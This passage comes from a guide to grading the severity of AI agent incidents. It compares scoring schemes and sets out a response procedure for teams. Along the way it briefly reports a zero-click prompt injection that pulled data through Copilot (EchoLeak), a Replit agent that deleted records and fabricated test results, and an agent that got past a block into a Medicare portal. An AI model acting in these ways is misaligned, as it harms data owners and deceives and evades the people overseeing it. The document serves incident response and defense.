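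Write access doesn't change the worst rating, because the data rating was already 3. The average becomes high because the domain stakes rise from 1 to 3, now that a false entry could send a payment to a thief. With the higher privilege rating alone, the average would have stayed at medium. The count rises to critical, although none of the three ratings is above 3. Under the questions, the ability to change payment records raises the band to high.

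Payment authority raises the ratings for both privilege and domain stakes to 4. Either rating alone would make the agent critical under the worst rule, but both are needed to make it critical under the average. The count can't reflect the change because it was already at three.

If the company removes the agent's access to contracts and bank details and lets it pay only from a list of invoice numbers, the ratings become 4, 1 and 4. The average falls to 3.0 and the count to two, so both rules give high instead of critical. A thief who hijacked the agent could still make it pay $2 million to a fraudulent vendor on the list, so the worst rating and the questions both stay at critical.

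The questions work well here because they were written for payments, but an agent that can read every employee's medical file would be rated medium under them. An organisation that prefers questions needs a separate set for each kind of harm it is concerned about.

BigID's rule gives yet another result. If looking up the public register involves calling an outside service, the agent meets one criterion from the start. It meets a second once it can read bank details, so it becomes high risk while it still has only read access. Adding write access and payment authority doesn't change the rating, because BigID has no higher tier.

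### EchoLeak, Replit and Medicare side by side

The next table applies four schemes to three incidents: EchoLeak, which let an email extract data through Copilot; the Replit deletion; and the OpenAI agent's entry into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. An asterisk marks a rating the author worked out from the scheme's published rules and the reported facts.

| Scheme | EchoLeak | Replit deletion | Medicare portal | What the scheme can't express |
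|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | 9.3 (Microsoft) or 7.5 (NVD) | No score* | 6.5 to 9.8* | Actual losses, and damage an agent does with access it was given |
| Microsoft's AI bug bar | Critical* | No row* | No row* | Accidents, and agents that attack other systems |
| AIVSS 0.8 | 8.3 or 9.5* | No score* | No score* | Data sensitivity, domain stakes, and agents as the source of an attack |
| Microsoft's P0 to P3 levels | No incident* | P0* | P1* | The size of the harm, recovery, and flaws nobody has used |

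No row gives all three cases a rating. The first three schemes rate flaws, and the fourth rates events.

#### CVSS

The Medicare incident scores between 6.5 and 9.8 under CVSS, depending on which impacts the analyst enters. The agent ran commands over the internet without an account, so exploitability is 3.887 if the attack was easy to repeat. It read some internal files and wrote a small test file. If those are low impacts on confidentiality and integrity, the combined loss is 1 − 0.78 × 0.78, or 0.392, and the impact is 2.514. Exploitability and impact add up to 6.401, which rounds up to 6.5 (medium). If an attacker could have used the same commands to take full control of the server, the score is 9.8. CVSS is meant to describe what an attacker could do with the flaw, so 6.5 is a minimum. The Replit deletion gets no score because no attacker gained anything from it.

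Even a published score needs a note about what it includes. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes another Copilot flaw with the same metric values that Microsoft chose for EchoLeak. As with EchoLeak, the official fix and the lack of proven exploit code lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1, which is rated "high", but the page still shows Microsoft's label, "critical". It also gives about a 0.5% chance that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. A company that records only "critical" loses both scores and the exploit probability.

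#### The bug bar

EchoLeak meets Microsoft's condition for critical because an attacker could take another user's data without a click. SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw made public in June 2026, needed one click on a crafted link, so it would be rated important under the table. Yet it could expose mail, files and the one-time login codes that Copilot had indexed, according to PointGuard AI's *Copilot SearchLeak Turns Search Into a Data Drain (CVE-2026-42824)*. The table's row for prompt injection doesn't account for the possibility that an attacker might use a stolen login code to get into other accounts.

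Microsoft's AI table has no row for the Replit incident, which involved no attacker, or for the Medicare case, where the flaw was in an ordinary website. The table also has no severity levels for harmful content. Microsoft classifies reports of harmful content only as in or out of scope.

#### AIVSS

AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 score, which INCIBE lists as pending for EchoLeak, so the two CVSS 3.1 scores give only an approximate result. Suppose the ten agent factors for Copilot add up to 3.5, since it could read widely but not change anything, and a detailed account of the attack is public. With no allowance for mitigation, NVD's 7.5 becomes 8.3 and Microsoft's 9.3 becomes 9.5. NVD's score is still high and Microsoft's is still critical. The factors would have to add up to at least 6 for both scores to be critical.

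The ten factors don't apply to the Medicare portal incident. They measure the abilities of an agent that has a flaw, but here the agent found a flaw in someone else's server. A rater could still score the agent's autonomy and tools, but the score would not describe the website that needs fixing.

#### The incident levels

The Replit deletion is P0 under Microsoft's definition because the agent damaged a system. It would stay at P0 after the rollback, since the definition covers harm an agent has already caused. But the rollback would change the answer to NIST's question about recoverability.

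A rollback may also leave some of the damage in place. The agent reportedly produced fake data and fabricated test results as well as deleting records (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1152*). A team that restored the database would have to check it against an independent source before treating every record as real.

The Medicare access fits P1 best, because the agent got round a block and nobody has confirmed harm to patients. P1 means high severity, while the minister, Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the level reflects that the agent defeated a control, while Marles was describing what the agent took. If the agency counted any unauthorised commands on its server as harm, the level would be P0.

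### A procedure for response teams

The worst rating is the safest rule for a first grade, because it is unlikely to underrate an incident. Its tendency to make everything critical matters less if the team rates only the incident in front of it, uses questions to put critical incidents in order, and changes the grade as evidence arrives. A team could follow these steps:

1. Stop the harm without destroying evidence. Revoke the agent's credentials and disable its tools, then copy its memory before anyone resets it. The Coalition for Secure AI lists a memory reset among its containment measures and calls for forensic copies first.
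2. Decide whether the team is rating a flaw, an incident or both, and give each its own rating. Use CVSS or a bug bar for the flaw and the remaining steps for the incident.
3. Rate privilege, data and domain stakes from 1 to 4, with a sentence of evidence for each. Under privilege, count only access that the agent used, tried to use or left open to others. If the evidence is missing, write "unknown" and use the highest rating that the team can't rule out.
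4. Take the worst of the three as the provisional grade.
5. If several incidents are critical, ask of each one whether the harm is still going on, whether anyone could be injured and whether anyone can undo the damage. Start with an incident that is still going on and could injure someone.
6. Check legal deadlines separately from the grade. Microsoft's workflow gives a single limit of 15 days for serious incidents under the EU AI Act, but some of the act's deadlines are shorter.
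7. Set a time for the next review before the meeting ends.

Guides set different targets for speed. OWASP's example for a critical incident is to contain it within 15 minutes, remove the cause within 4 hours and restore service within 8. Microsoft allows 15 minutes to classify the incident and an hour to contain it. A small company without night staff may not be able to meet either set of targets, and should set times it can meet.

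#### What to record

Because running the agent again may not reproduce the incident, the record should include:

- each grade, with the time, the reason and the person who decided
- the three ratings behind it, and which of them were unknown
- the instructions the agent had, the text it read, its exact outputs and the version of the model
- every tool the agent called, with the logs of the systems it reached
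- the credentials it used, and any approval a person gave
- whether anyone attacked the agent, kept separate from the severity.

Logs can expire during an investigation. Microsoft's workflow keeps records of approvals and agents' identities for three years after an investigation ends, but by default it keeps detailed traces of agents' policy checks for 90 days. The team should suspend automatic deletion as soon as it opens a case.

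#### When to regrade

The team should review the grade whenever one of these things happens:

- A new log shows what the agent read, changed or sent.
- Another victim, or another agent with the same credentials, turns up.
- Staff test a backup or try to recover money, whether or not it works.
- A control that the team had relied on turns out not to have worked.

It should also review the grade at fixed times, in case nothing else prompts a review. OWASP suggests updating the people involved hourly during a critical incident and daily during a high one, and these updates are convenient times to check the grade.

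A credible sign of greater harm is enough to raise a grade, but lowering it requires records that the agent couldn't have altered. The absence of an alert isn't enough to justify a lower grade. In the Medicare case, Cyprus Mail reports, Albanese said investigators would look into why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends holding a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident. The review is a good time to settle the final grade.
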